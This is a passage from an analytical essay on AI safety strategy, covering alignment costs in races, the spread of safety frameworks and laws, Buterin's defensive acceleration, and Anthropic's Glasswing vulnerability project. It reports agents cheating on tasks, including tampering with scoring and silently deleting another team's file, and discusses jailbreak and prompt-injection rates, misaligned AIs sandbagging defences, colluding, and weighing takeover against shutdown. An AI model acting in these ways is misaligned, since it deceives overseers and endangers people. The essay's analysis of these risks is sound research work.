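When a developer publishes a safety method, its rivals avoid the cost of the research but still bear the cost of using the method. If this remaining part of the alignment cost is low enough, each developer does better by using the method, whatever its rivals do.

The example of North and South gives a rough idea of how fast a safe method has to be. In that example, careful work never finished before hasty work, so both countries hurried. Now suppose that a published method speeds up careful work, so that a careful country finishes before a hasty one with probability p. The careful country scores 100 if it wins. If it loses, it scores 20 when the hasty system is safe, which has a three in four chance, and 0 otherwise. Its average score is therefore 100p + 15(1 − p). Hurrying against the same rival scores 45, so caution is better if p is above about 35 percent. Against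 a careful rival, the threshold is 27 percent. A safe method can therefore be somewhat slower than a hasty one and still spread.

However, the threshold depends on how dangerous a country thinks haste is. The table repeats the calculation for other beliefs.

| Believed chance that hasty work goes wrong | How often careful work must beat hasty work before caution is always the better choice |
|---|---|
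| 50% | 22% |
| 25% | 35% |
| 5% | 47% |
| 0% | More than 50% |

A safety method that did not slow development would let a careful country win half the time. A country that sees a 5 percent risk will therefore accept hardly any slowdown, and one that sees no risk will adopt the method only if it speeds up the project. The rivals that most need a safety method are also the hardest to persuade to use one.

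One safety method did spread widely because it made products better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give highly rated ones. *The case for a negative alignment tax* uses RLHF as an example of a safety method that also improves performance. It made models' answers less toxic and dangerous, and it made the models better at tasks and conversation. But the essay also expresses doubt that RLHF will be enough for much more capable systems. RLHF trains a model to look good to its raters, and a scheming system would do that anyway.

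### Why a method that works may not spread

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain gives up most of its research speed by making its AI reason in English. Even if OpenBrain had published that method, DeepCent would probably have refused to accept the same slowdown.

Even much milder measures take more than research to put in place. Since May 2025, Anthropic has used classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers, to stop people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, describes the work involved in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's products and keep both running smoothly and cheaply as they changed. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and decided who should be exempt. Partners that offer Claude on their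 own platforms had to run the same classifiers. A rival that read all of Anthropic's research would still have to do this work itself. Karnofsky isn't sure that the result was worth the effort. He thinks safety policies should aim for the most risk reduction per "unit of business pain", partly because burdensome measures with small benefits turn people against safety work in general.

People also disagree about the cost of testing. If a company spends $25 million on internal safety tests and $25 billion on training runs, the tests add 0.1% to the bill. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* objects that this comparison works only if the testing is completely separate from the company's other work, which it never is. People have to coordinate with the testers, which slows each round of improvement. The delay would matter most during takeoff.

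Careless companies may turn down even convincing safety research for financial reasons, according to *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*. Careful companies have the same incentives, but their leaders' values partly counteract them. The essay allows that every company might adopt a little of the research, which could make even the worst ones safer. That seems likely for cheap measures, but safety measures will probably cost more as models improve. Anthropic (2026) reports that it could afford its present safeguards without help from others, but warns that it may not be able to afford the next ones. It cites a RAND report that describes protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible", and publishing research can't make that kind of security cheap.

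### How the race to the top is supposed to work

Rivals need a reason to adopt burdensome safety measures, and Anthropic hopes that competition will provide one. A company first has to build models that compete with the best while taking visibly more care than its rivals. Customers who want dependable models then buy from it, and researchers who worry about AI work there. Regulators see that its precautions are practical and start to expect them from everyone. Rivals adopt the same precautions to avoid losing business and staff. Once they have, the first company no longer stands out, so it has to do more.

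For this to work, outsiders must be able to tell which company is safer and care enough to act on it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accepts in *Don’t rely on a race to the top* that this happens with faults that customers notice. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both had models that their users couldn't fully trust, and whichever company solved the problem first would put pressure on the other to catch up. But Adler distinguishes between encouraging companies to be safer and making sure that none of them acts unsafely. He calls the second the "adoption problem" and doesn't think competition can solve it.

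Customers pay mainly for what benefits them. A bank wants a model that won't delete its files, but it gains little from a model that refuses to help a stranger make a biological weapon. The bank also can't tell whether a model that behaves well is scheming. The market might therefore strongly reward reliability but do almost nothing about the dangers that could lead to AI takeover.

A customer may even punish a company for its limits. Dubach (2026) recounts in *Two Anthropics* how Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The US Defense Department then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A court in California found one designation unconstitutional, but a federal appeals court upheld a parallel one in September 2026, and its ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by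 the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Those limits concern how people use AI rather than misalignment, but other companies will have noticed how the Defense Department responded to them.

The two routes also conflict somewhat, because a company that wins customers through safety has a reason to keep its best methods secret, while the first route depends on it publishing them. If the company publishes its policies but not its engineering, rivals will find it easier to copy the policies than to provide the same protection.

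### What has spread since 2023

The safety framework is the clearest example of a practice spreading. It is a document that sets out how a company will test for dangerous capabilities and which safeguards it will use if it finds them. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and later said it hoped the policy would be a prototype for other companies. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a few months, but Adler points out that Meta took 17 months.

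| Practice | Anthropic began | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | September 2023 | 11 by early 2026 |
| Classifiers against help with biological weapons | May 2025 | Some have similar ones, according to Anthropic |
| Regular public reports on overall risk, including from some unreleased models | February 2026 | None in a structured way when Williams and Freund wrote |

The newest practice has had little time to spread, so its absence elsewhere isn't strong evidence of failure. But a framework is much easier to copy than a set of classifiers, since a company can write one without changing its products.

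Companies can copy weaker commitments as well as stronger ones. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its implied promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. Williams and Freund worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will use this as an excuse to weaken their own without adding the new reports that Anthropic did. In the same revision, Anthropic promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and can match them at a similar cost. Williams and Freund want other companies to promise the same, though this wouldn't require anyone to copy a better safeguard that was much more expensive.

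### Whether companies were copying one another

The similarity between the frameworks doesn't prove that Anthropic's example led to the others. Dubach suggests that companies may have developed them in parallel under similar regulatory pressure. They may also have got the idea from the same people. Karnofsky and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked on the idea together in 2023 and promoted it for AI developers in general.

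The timing of Meta's framework suggests that government pressure mattered. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework that month. Imitation is a better explanation for OpenAI, which acted within a few months, before making that promise. Imitation may also explain the spread of classifiers, although companies worried about the same misuse could have developed them separately.

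The two explanations are partly compatible, because the race to the top is meant to work through regulators too. Governments may have found it easier to ask for frameworks once a leading company had one. The theory would be weaker if governments would have asked for much the same thing anyway. Nobody can observe that directly, so it is reasonable to give Anthropic some credit for the early frameworks and less for the later ones.

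Dubach proposes a more useful test, comparing how fast safety practices and capabilities spread. In his view, capabilities were spreading faster as of May 2026. Published estimates put the best Chinese models only three to nine months behind the best American ones, so Meta's 17-month response time supports his view, while OpenAI's quick response doesn't. But the comparison favors safety, because it sets the time needed to publish a document against the time needed to build a working model.

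### How much practice still differs

The models' behavior is a better test of what has spread. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and a model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

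Cheating here means tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space on storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report this.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
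|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | Google | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The worst model cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best. Market pressure against cheating should be strong, because a customer whose agent cheats has paid for work the agent didn't do. If competition still leaves a gap this large, it will probably do less about dangers that customers can't see. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reported that the open-weight models with high cheating rates include some from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot. Whatever OpenAI and Anthropic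 do to prevent cheating has apparently not reached their foreign rivals.

Newer models also show signs of improvement. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and every Gemini 4 model did far better than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some of Google's improvement may come from comparing larger models with a smaller one, but the results are consistent with companies working on the problem and the slower ones catching up.

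Faisal gives a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, so the order of the best models may be partly luck, though the gap between the best and the worst is much too large to be luck. A low score also doesn't show that a model is aligned. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the British government's AI Security Institute found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations, and a model that recognized a test might behave better in it than in real use. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. It pays for the public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

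No company came first on everything. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. On chemical weapons, an attacker had a 1.4 percent chance per attempt of getting past the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7 percent chance with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, at least one in ten tries would succeed about 13 percent of the time against Astra and 44 percent against Neon. A customer who wanted to reward the safer company would have to decide which danger mattered most. Still, a public comparison gives customers information they can act on, which the race to the top has mostly lacked.

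### Whether a careful company speeds up the race

Rivals pay attention to a careful company only if its models are among the best. The company therefore has to help build the technology it fears, and critics think the harm from this outweighs the benefit of its example.

Before founding Anthropic, several of its founders worked at OpenAI on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that came before ChatGPT. The journalist Karen Hao reports that Dario Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale up its models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, partly to increase OpenAI's lead and give it time to make the models safe. When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, the model drew the attention of researchers at Google, DeepMind, Meta and several Chinese companies, and helped show these rivals what to build.

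The critics make a similar complaint about Anthropic's own models. The company trained its first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Some early investors left conversations with Amodei believing that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, though some employees remember this as a strategy, not a promise. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which by the company's own account did advance the frontier.

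Defenders of Anthropic reply that powerful AI was coming anyway and that one more company makes little difference to how soon it arrives. Most people who build AI don't share these fears, so a careful company that stayed out of the race would not persuade them to stop. It would also lose the chance to study the most capable models, which Bowman's checklist lists as essential for safety research. The critics answer that progress was not inevitable in the early years, because Google and the Chinese companies didn't invest heavily in very large language models until ChatGPT showed that they could be profitable.

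Both sides could be right about different years. When only a few groups were building large language models, one group could significantly change the pace. By late 2026 there were several strong competitors, and the others would slow down much less if one withdrew. Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports the critics, since an extra team usually makes the race more dangerous, but it doesn't include a team that changes how the others behave. If Anthropic's example did bring forward the frameworks and classifiers, that benefit could outweigh a small acceleration, though it was much smaller if governments would have obtained them anyway.

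### Turning a practice into law

A law can make companies continue a practice after competition has stopped rewarding it. Karnofsky and his collaborators had this in mind from the start. Regulators find it politically and practically easier to require a precaution when many large developers already use it or have said it matters. Voluntary frameworks could then become a minimum for everyone.

Several American states have followed this path, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) describes. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers, and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It also requires published frameworks, but allows only 72 hours to report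 a critical safety incident. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. Williams and Freund consider the companies' voluntary frameworks a foundation for both laws and for similar rules in the European Union.

These laws are better at preserving a practice than at making it strict. SB 53 had been in force for nearly two months when Anthropic removed its implied promise to pause. The law required the company to have a framework, but didn't require the framework to include that promise. A company with a weak framework could comply by publishing it and following it.

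Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The law goes further than most companies have chosen to. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's own policy requires outside review of its risk reports only under narrow conditions. Audits would also help the market, because customers could see more than each company chose to publish about itself.

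In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the New York legislator Alex Bores points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI replies that it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, such as a formal policy for telling the public about serious incidents. If companies expected to win customers by proving that they were safe, more of them would presumably ask for audits, though a company might oppose a state audit law because it prefers a single national rule.

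State laws also have little effect on a government-backed project in China. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that countries harmonize their rules to avoid a race to the bottom, but that would require international cooperation. Without it, a foreign project that sold little in the United States would adopt only the methods its leaders thought worthwhile. If they put the risk of haste at 5 percent, as in the third row of the first table, they would adopt a method only if it let them move almost as fast as they could without safeguards.

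## Defensive acceleration

Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, aims to make a country harder to hurt even if a reckless rival won't copy its safety methods. Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder, coined the name in 2023 and later applied the idea to AI takeover. Much of it needs no international agreement, because a country can filter its air and repair its software whatever its rivals do.

### What makes a technology defensive

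Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, distinguishes technologies that make it easier to attack people, in the broad sense of acting against their interests, from those that make it easier for people to protect themselves. He counts nuclear weapons as offensive and nuclear power as neutral, and admits that many technologies could fall on either side. He describes four kinds of defence.

| Kind | Main threats | Some of Buterin's examples |
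|---|---|---|
| Physical | War, broken supply chains | Satellite internet, tools for living without long supply chains |
| Biological | Natural and engineered diseases | Air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, fast vaccines, wastewater monitoring |
| Cyber | Hackers and thieves, whom everyone can recognise as attackers | Secure chips in phones, hardened operating systems, cryptography |
| Information | Deception, where people may disagree about who the attacker is | Crowd-written fact checks, prediction markets, scam warnings |

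The first row includes more than weapons because Buterin expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from failed supply chains, not the blasts and initial radiation. A town's ability to feed itself therefore improves its defense without threatening anyone else.

### Why he doesn't want a guardian

Many plans for surviving dangerous technology give one powerful body the job of stopping threats. In AI, that could mean letting one company, government or international project build superintelligence first and trusting it to restrain everyone else. Buterin objects that this body might itself become the threat. Where attack is easy, people need a strong protector, and the protector may end up ruling them. He prefers the example of Switzerland, whose mountains make it hard to invade. He thinks this is partly why Switzerland can leave so much power to its cantons and settle major questions by referendum.

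He also doubts that people would accept a guardian. He ran nine small online polls asking whether people would rather delay advanced AI by ten years or let a single group have it ten years before everyone else. Respondents preferred delay in all nine, whether the group was a company, a government or an international body. However, they were his followers, not a representative sample of the public.

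The alternative is many AIs, none of them dominant. In 2023 Buterin thought this balance would probably be unstable. Ethereum's developers, for example, try to keep any one version of its software from running more than half the network, and it took deliberate work to bring the leading version's share from over 70 percent to under 45. An AI improving itself could pull ahead much faster than people could respond. Buterin hoped that people would instead develop AI as a tool and eventually connect it to their own brains so that they could keep up. His early doubt matters because his later argument depends on defenders having AI nearly as good as the attacker's.

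### Time to build the defences

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) answers the criticism he found most compelling, that there may not be enough time to build these defences. People could build them all first if strong AI were fifty years away, but if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence three years after that, they would also have to slow down the dangerous work.

Buterin would start by making users liable for the harm AI does, along with the companies that offer or develop it, since many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe. He also suggests holding owners liable if an AI hijacks their equipment to cause catastrophic harm, which would give laboratories and data centres a strong reason to secure their machines. A single country could pass such a law, though it would do little about armies, which he considers the most likely source of a disaster.

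If liability weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so no government could quietly exempt its army. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much compute makes AI research three times as fast. If so, two years would bring roughly eight months of ordinary progress under a 90 percent cut, or two and a half months under a 99 percent cut.

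This "soft pause" needs the kind of international cooperation that the rest of d/acc can do without. Buterin doesn't see that as a problem, since he thinks limits should apply equally to every country. He criticises the idea that the United States should win the race and then force limits on China. But he regards both liability and the pause as stopgaps, because whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years, and the defences have to be ready by then.

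### The reply to AI 2027

In the racing ending of *AI 2027*, a misaligned superintelligence called Consensus-1 infects almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that the attacker's powers grow enormously in this story while everyone else's defences stay about the same, even though the scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI in that world can cover forests and fields with factories, the second-strongest can put sensors and filters in buildings.

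Buterin combines several measures against disease. Cleaner air might cut transmission fourfold. Tests that told people within hours that they were infected might cut it another threefold, and even a crude boost to the immune system might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18 (4 × 3 × 1.5). In a population without immunity, each person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others. An eighteenfold cut would reduce that to one or fewer, so outbreaks would stop growing. But Buterin estimates the combined effect at a factor of 10 to 20, and a tenfold cut would not be enough to stop measles.

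A weapon designed to spread unnoticed would be harder to stop. If no test could detect it, infected people would not know to stay at home, and the cut would be only sixfold. Buterin therefore puts much of his hope in devices that continuously read genetic material from the environment and raise an alarm when they find an unfamiliar virus.

These measures would not help much if Consensus-1 could hack all of them at once. Buterin expects cybersecurity to favour the defender in the long run, because a developer with a good enough bug-finding AI can search its own code before releasing it. He acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most experts. He points to a long decline in the number of bugs per thousand lines of the most carefully written code, but he got that trend from a survey compiled by an AI research tool, so it is weak evidence. He also argues that the hundred million AI copies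 in *AI 2027*, thinking at 2,400 times human speed, wouldn't deserve to be called superintelligent if they couldn't write secure code for the few systems that keep people alive. This only shows that they could write such code, and they might not do so for people they were planning to attack.

An AI might also persuade people that they don't need defences. Buterin proposes giving each person a loyal AI that runs on their own device and warns them of attempts to manipulate them. A Taiwanese app already checks messages for scams and rumours in roughly this way. Buterin doubts that everyone would have such an assistant in time, but thinks it might be enough if politicians, officials and key programmers did.

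All three arguments depend on defenders having AI close to the attacker's level. Buterin acknowledges that defence is unrealistic in exactly the worlds where one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. He therefore thinks racing to beat China makes the world less safe, and he wants capable models to spread widely, though he doesn't want faster progress at the frontier. This conflicts with the plans for a large American lead. A country two years ahead might be able to slow down safely, but if its AI turned out to be misaligned, nobody else would have comparable AI to use against it.

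### A head start against hackers

A leader can reduce that conflict by giving defenders early access to its best system. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says the company would hold back a general release and first let selected organisations use the model to secure their own software. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million worth of free use.

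The model soon found flaws that people had missed for decades. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. That May, an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two Firefox versions before.

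The head start was probably about half a year. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Attackers can remove the safeguards from open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that these models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, so one might match Mythos Preview by October or November. It might take longer, because Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) put Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws about seven months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better in practice at finding them.

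Glasswing is a form of defensive acceleration in which Anthropic controls who gets the model. A hospital or a small country that it didn't choose had to wait, or rely on the partners to fix the software they all used. Anthropic widened access quickly, though. It added about 150 organisations in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), and since October qualifying security professionals have been able to apply for access to its most capable models. Buterin's argument that defenders eventually win depends on everyone having good bug-finding tools. But releasing them to everyone on the first day would have given attackers the same tools before the old flaws were fixed.

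### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Researchers and companies recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, as Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security company VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. Most of these flaws probably existed already, so the rise doesn't mean software got worse.

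Attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, and that share has barely changed, but the number of exploited flaws still grows with the total. At that rate, attackers exploited about 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 of those recorded the year before. If attack were running far ahead of defence, one would expect attackers to exploit a much larger share of the flaws people find, and AI has not yet allowed them to do that.

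Fixing vulnerabilities has gone much more slowly than finding them, at least in open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scans this software itself and keeps a public ledger of the results. The figures for fixes below come from that ledger, as quoted by Openwall (2026) in May and counted in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) in September and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) in November.

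| Count in 2026 | Suspected flaws found | Marked as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| May | 23,019 | 97 |
| September | 26,153 | 202 |
| November | 37,966 | 217 |

Comparing those two columns exaggerates the problem, because maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has told them about. It is fairer to count only the flaws that Anthropic has reported. In May the maintainers had fixed 97 out of 1,596, or 6 percent. In November they had fixed 217, or about 4 percent, and had reports of 4,866 more, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, so they were falling further behind.

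The first delay comes from checking that each suspected flaw is real before reporting it. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that by October people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000. Maintainers then have to deal with the reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes. Reports can also waste maintainers' time. By VulnCheck's count, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received through Anthropic's new scanning service.

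AI can write fixes too, but it has been less reliable at this. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested two leading models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on repairing six serious and complicated flaws. The models rarely closed every route an attacker could use without also changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests but left the cause in place. Newer models have since replaced both, and six hard cases may not represent ordinary bugs, but the result explains why skilled people still have to check each repair.

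Software flaws get fixed faster when whoever reports them also supplies a fix, or when a company can repair its own code. The security company Trail of Bits lists 2,036 potential bugs that its open-source project has reported. Maintainers have accepted fixes for 466 of them, or 23 percent, and fixes for another 213 are awaiting approval. Companies that repair their own software don't have to wait for volunteer maintainers. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for businesses, customers used Claude to patch over 2,100 flaws.

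Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix flaws in their own products without reporting them in Anthropic's ledger. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, as Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026). The ledger may also be missing some open-source fixes. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the standard public catalogue of flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number that the ledger marks as fixed, and developers usually publish such an entry together with a fix.

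The evidence from 2026 therefore supports about half of Buterin's prediction. AI lets developers find their own bugs before attackers do, and large companies have used it to fix far more of them than before. But half a year was far too short to repair the open-source code that those companies and everyone else depend on. Anthropic describes the present as a risky interim, in which people find flaws quickly but patch them slowly, and expects software to be much safer afterwards. How long the interim lasts depends mainly on the supply of skilled people, unless AI gets much better at writing and checking repairs.

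### Why biology is slower

A software company can send a patch to a billion devices in a day at almost no cost per device, but workers have to install air filters and ultraviolet lamps one building at a time, and somebody has to pay for the electricity and replace the parts. An attacker doesn't have this problem, because a disease copies itself. Buterin noted in 2023 that a person could already design a genetic sequence, order it from a laboratory and receive it within five days. He added that an engineered disease might give no clue to who had made it, so threats of retaliation would do little to prevent an attack.

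His calculation about measles assumes that the defences are everywhere. Suppose they cover only some of the contacts between people, and cut transmission there eighteenfold. They would have to cover 71 percent of contacts to stop a disease that each infected person would otherwise pass to three others, and about 99 percent if that number were 15, as with measles. A country halfway through installing its defences would slow an epidemic and save many lives, but it would not stop a very contagious disease.

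Vaccines could protect people whom air filters miss. Buterin wants a system that detects a new pandemic and gives people around the world a locally made vaccine within a month. That would be very fast, but if cases doubled every three days, a thousand infections would still become a million in that time. He therefore relies on clean air to slow the disease while people make the vaccine.

Buterin agrees that many of these measures look unrealistic on a short timescale, but he argues that AI 2027 doesn't describe a world like ours, since its robots build factories all over the planet within a few years. Those robots arrive late in the story, though, and misaligned systems control most of them. People who wanted the defences in place beforehand would have to install them with ordinary workers and budgets, and might have less time than he expected. When he wrote his reply, the length of task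 that AI could complete alone was doubling about every seven months. METR put the doubling time at 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026).

It is also unclear who would pay. Clean air in public places benefits everyone who breathes it, so no single buyer has much reason to cover the cost. Buterin has spent years designing ways to fund public goods like this, and a charity he supports has paid for research on ultraviolet light, air quality and open-source vaccines, but that is very far from equipping the world's buildings. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that defence arrives in time by default, and asks why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the first cases appeared.

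### When the attacker builds the defences

Glasswing's partners were defending themselves against human attackers, with an AI they had reason to think was mostly on their side. The main objection to Buterin's reply is that a misaligned superintelligence would take away that advantage. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, says that in the racing ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. DeepCent's AI is misaligned too, so no company could supply the trustworthy assistants Buterin wants people to have. The best AI systems would design the filters, vaccines and secure code, and they could do a poor job on any that might stop them.

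Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might take over research and the economy, replied that people might notice the AI holding back. They could ask it for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for a separate list. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, that would be suspicious, and people could train the AI to stop holding back. Kokotajlo doubted that this evidence would persuade anyone. An AI could fund plenty of impressive projects and neglect only the ones that mattered, and the company's leaders, who already trusted it, would see a reasonable difference of opinion. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, thought the test could work if nearly everyone at the company distrusted the AI and insisted on the test. Kokotajlo accepted that this would be a different situation.

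If a company had an aligned AI, the outcome would depend on how far it was behind the frontier. Kokotajlo fears that six months would be too much during takeoff, because the stronger AI could think of an attack that the weaker one hadn't prepared for. He would feel better with several American companies within three months of the frontier, but he expects aligning an AI to set a company back by more than that. Davidson thinks six months would be fine, because an AI that wants to take over also has to build things in the physical world, which takes years and would give an aligned rival time to respond. They disagree about whether thinking or building limits an attack. Kokotajlo looks right about hacking, which needs almost no building, and Davidson looks right about robot armies. A biological attack falls between them, because making a virus requires much less construction than defending against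 it.

Finnveden argues that if all the superintelligences were misaligned, they would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains, as the American and Chinese AIs do in the racing ending of *AI 2027*. Davidson sees no reason for them to side only with one another, since one could expose the others in return for a share of the future, and people can at least back their promises with courts and contracts. Finnveden thinks humans could make such offers but doubts that they would.

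Buterin thinks defences against a superintelligence would be enough if they left it unsure of winning a war, even if they couldn't ensure that people would win. Suppose an AI expected to get 90 percent of what it wanted by staying peaceful, everything if it attacked and won, and nothing if it attacked and failed. It would attack only if it thought its chance of success was above 90 percent, so defences that stopped one attack in five would deter it. But an AI that expected people to discover it and shut it down might expect to get only 20 percent by waiting, and would attack if it thought its chance of success was above 20 percent. Partial defences are therefore most useful against an AI that doesn't expect to be shut down, and much less useful once people have begun to suspect it.

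Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that a real takeover would probably be messier than the one in the scenario, that longer timelines would leave more room for defence, and that it is dangerous to assume one dominant AI is the only way forward. But he thinks defence can't replace alignment, because a country with a perfectly secure power grid could still lose to an army of robots. He wants international coordination to make it likely that the most powerful AIs are trustworthy.

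This objection is weakest against defences that people finish before they have to rely on an AI they can't trust. An air filter that engineers tested in 2026 will keep working whatever goals an AI has in 2030, as long as nobody can switch it off remotely. Some software can have a similar advantage, because a small, simple program can check a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. The user then doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote the code or the proof. People still have to get the specification right, and Buterin expects mistakes there to be one of the last sources of bugs.

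## Whether leaders slow down when they can

A lead helps with safety only if whoever holds it is willing to slow down. In *AI 2027* the two endings diverge because at least two members of a ten-person committee vote differently. During 2026 the heads of real AI companies said a lot about whether and under what conditions they would slow down, and a few of them changed how their companies work.

Support for a joint slowdown is weak evidence that a developer would slow down alone. In the example of North and South, each country would sincerely welcome mutual caution, even if it intended to hurry regardless of what the other did. A company gives stronger evidence when it delays at its own expense while its rivals are free to continue, or when it lets outsiders check what it is doing.

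### The promise Anthropic made in 2023

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic came close to promising to hold back on its own. The company set out a series of capability levels and the safeguards each would require. As Williams and Freund describe it, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The commitment applied whatever other developers were doing.

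Anthropic's promise described the safeguards for its lower levels in detail but left level 4 and above, which covered the most dangerous systems, largely undefined. The company planned to fill them in when it understood the risks better. It already suspected that one company might be unable to provide some of the later safeguards, such as preventing foreign governments from misusing a model, and hoped that by then governments would see the danger and help.

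Anthropic now says that this hope has not worked out and that the capability levels were much harder to recognise than it had expected. In biology, for example, its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the end. The company applied the safeguards anyway. But because it was unsure of the risk, it had a weak case for asking anyone else to act, and the federal government had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety.

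Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher levels so loosely that they were easy to meet. It thought this would defeat the purpose, and in February 2026 it replaced the promise with something weaker.

Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept its original promise once that became difficult. The safeguards Anthropic had needed until then were affordable, and it never had to stop while its rivals continued.

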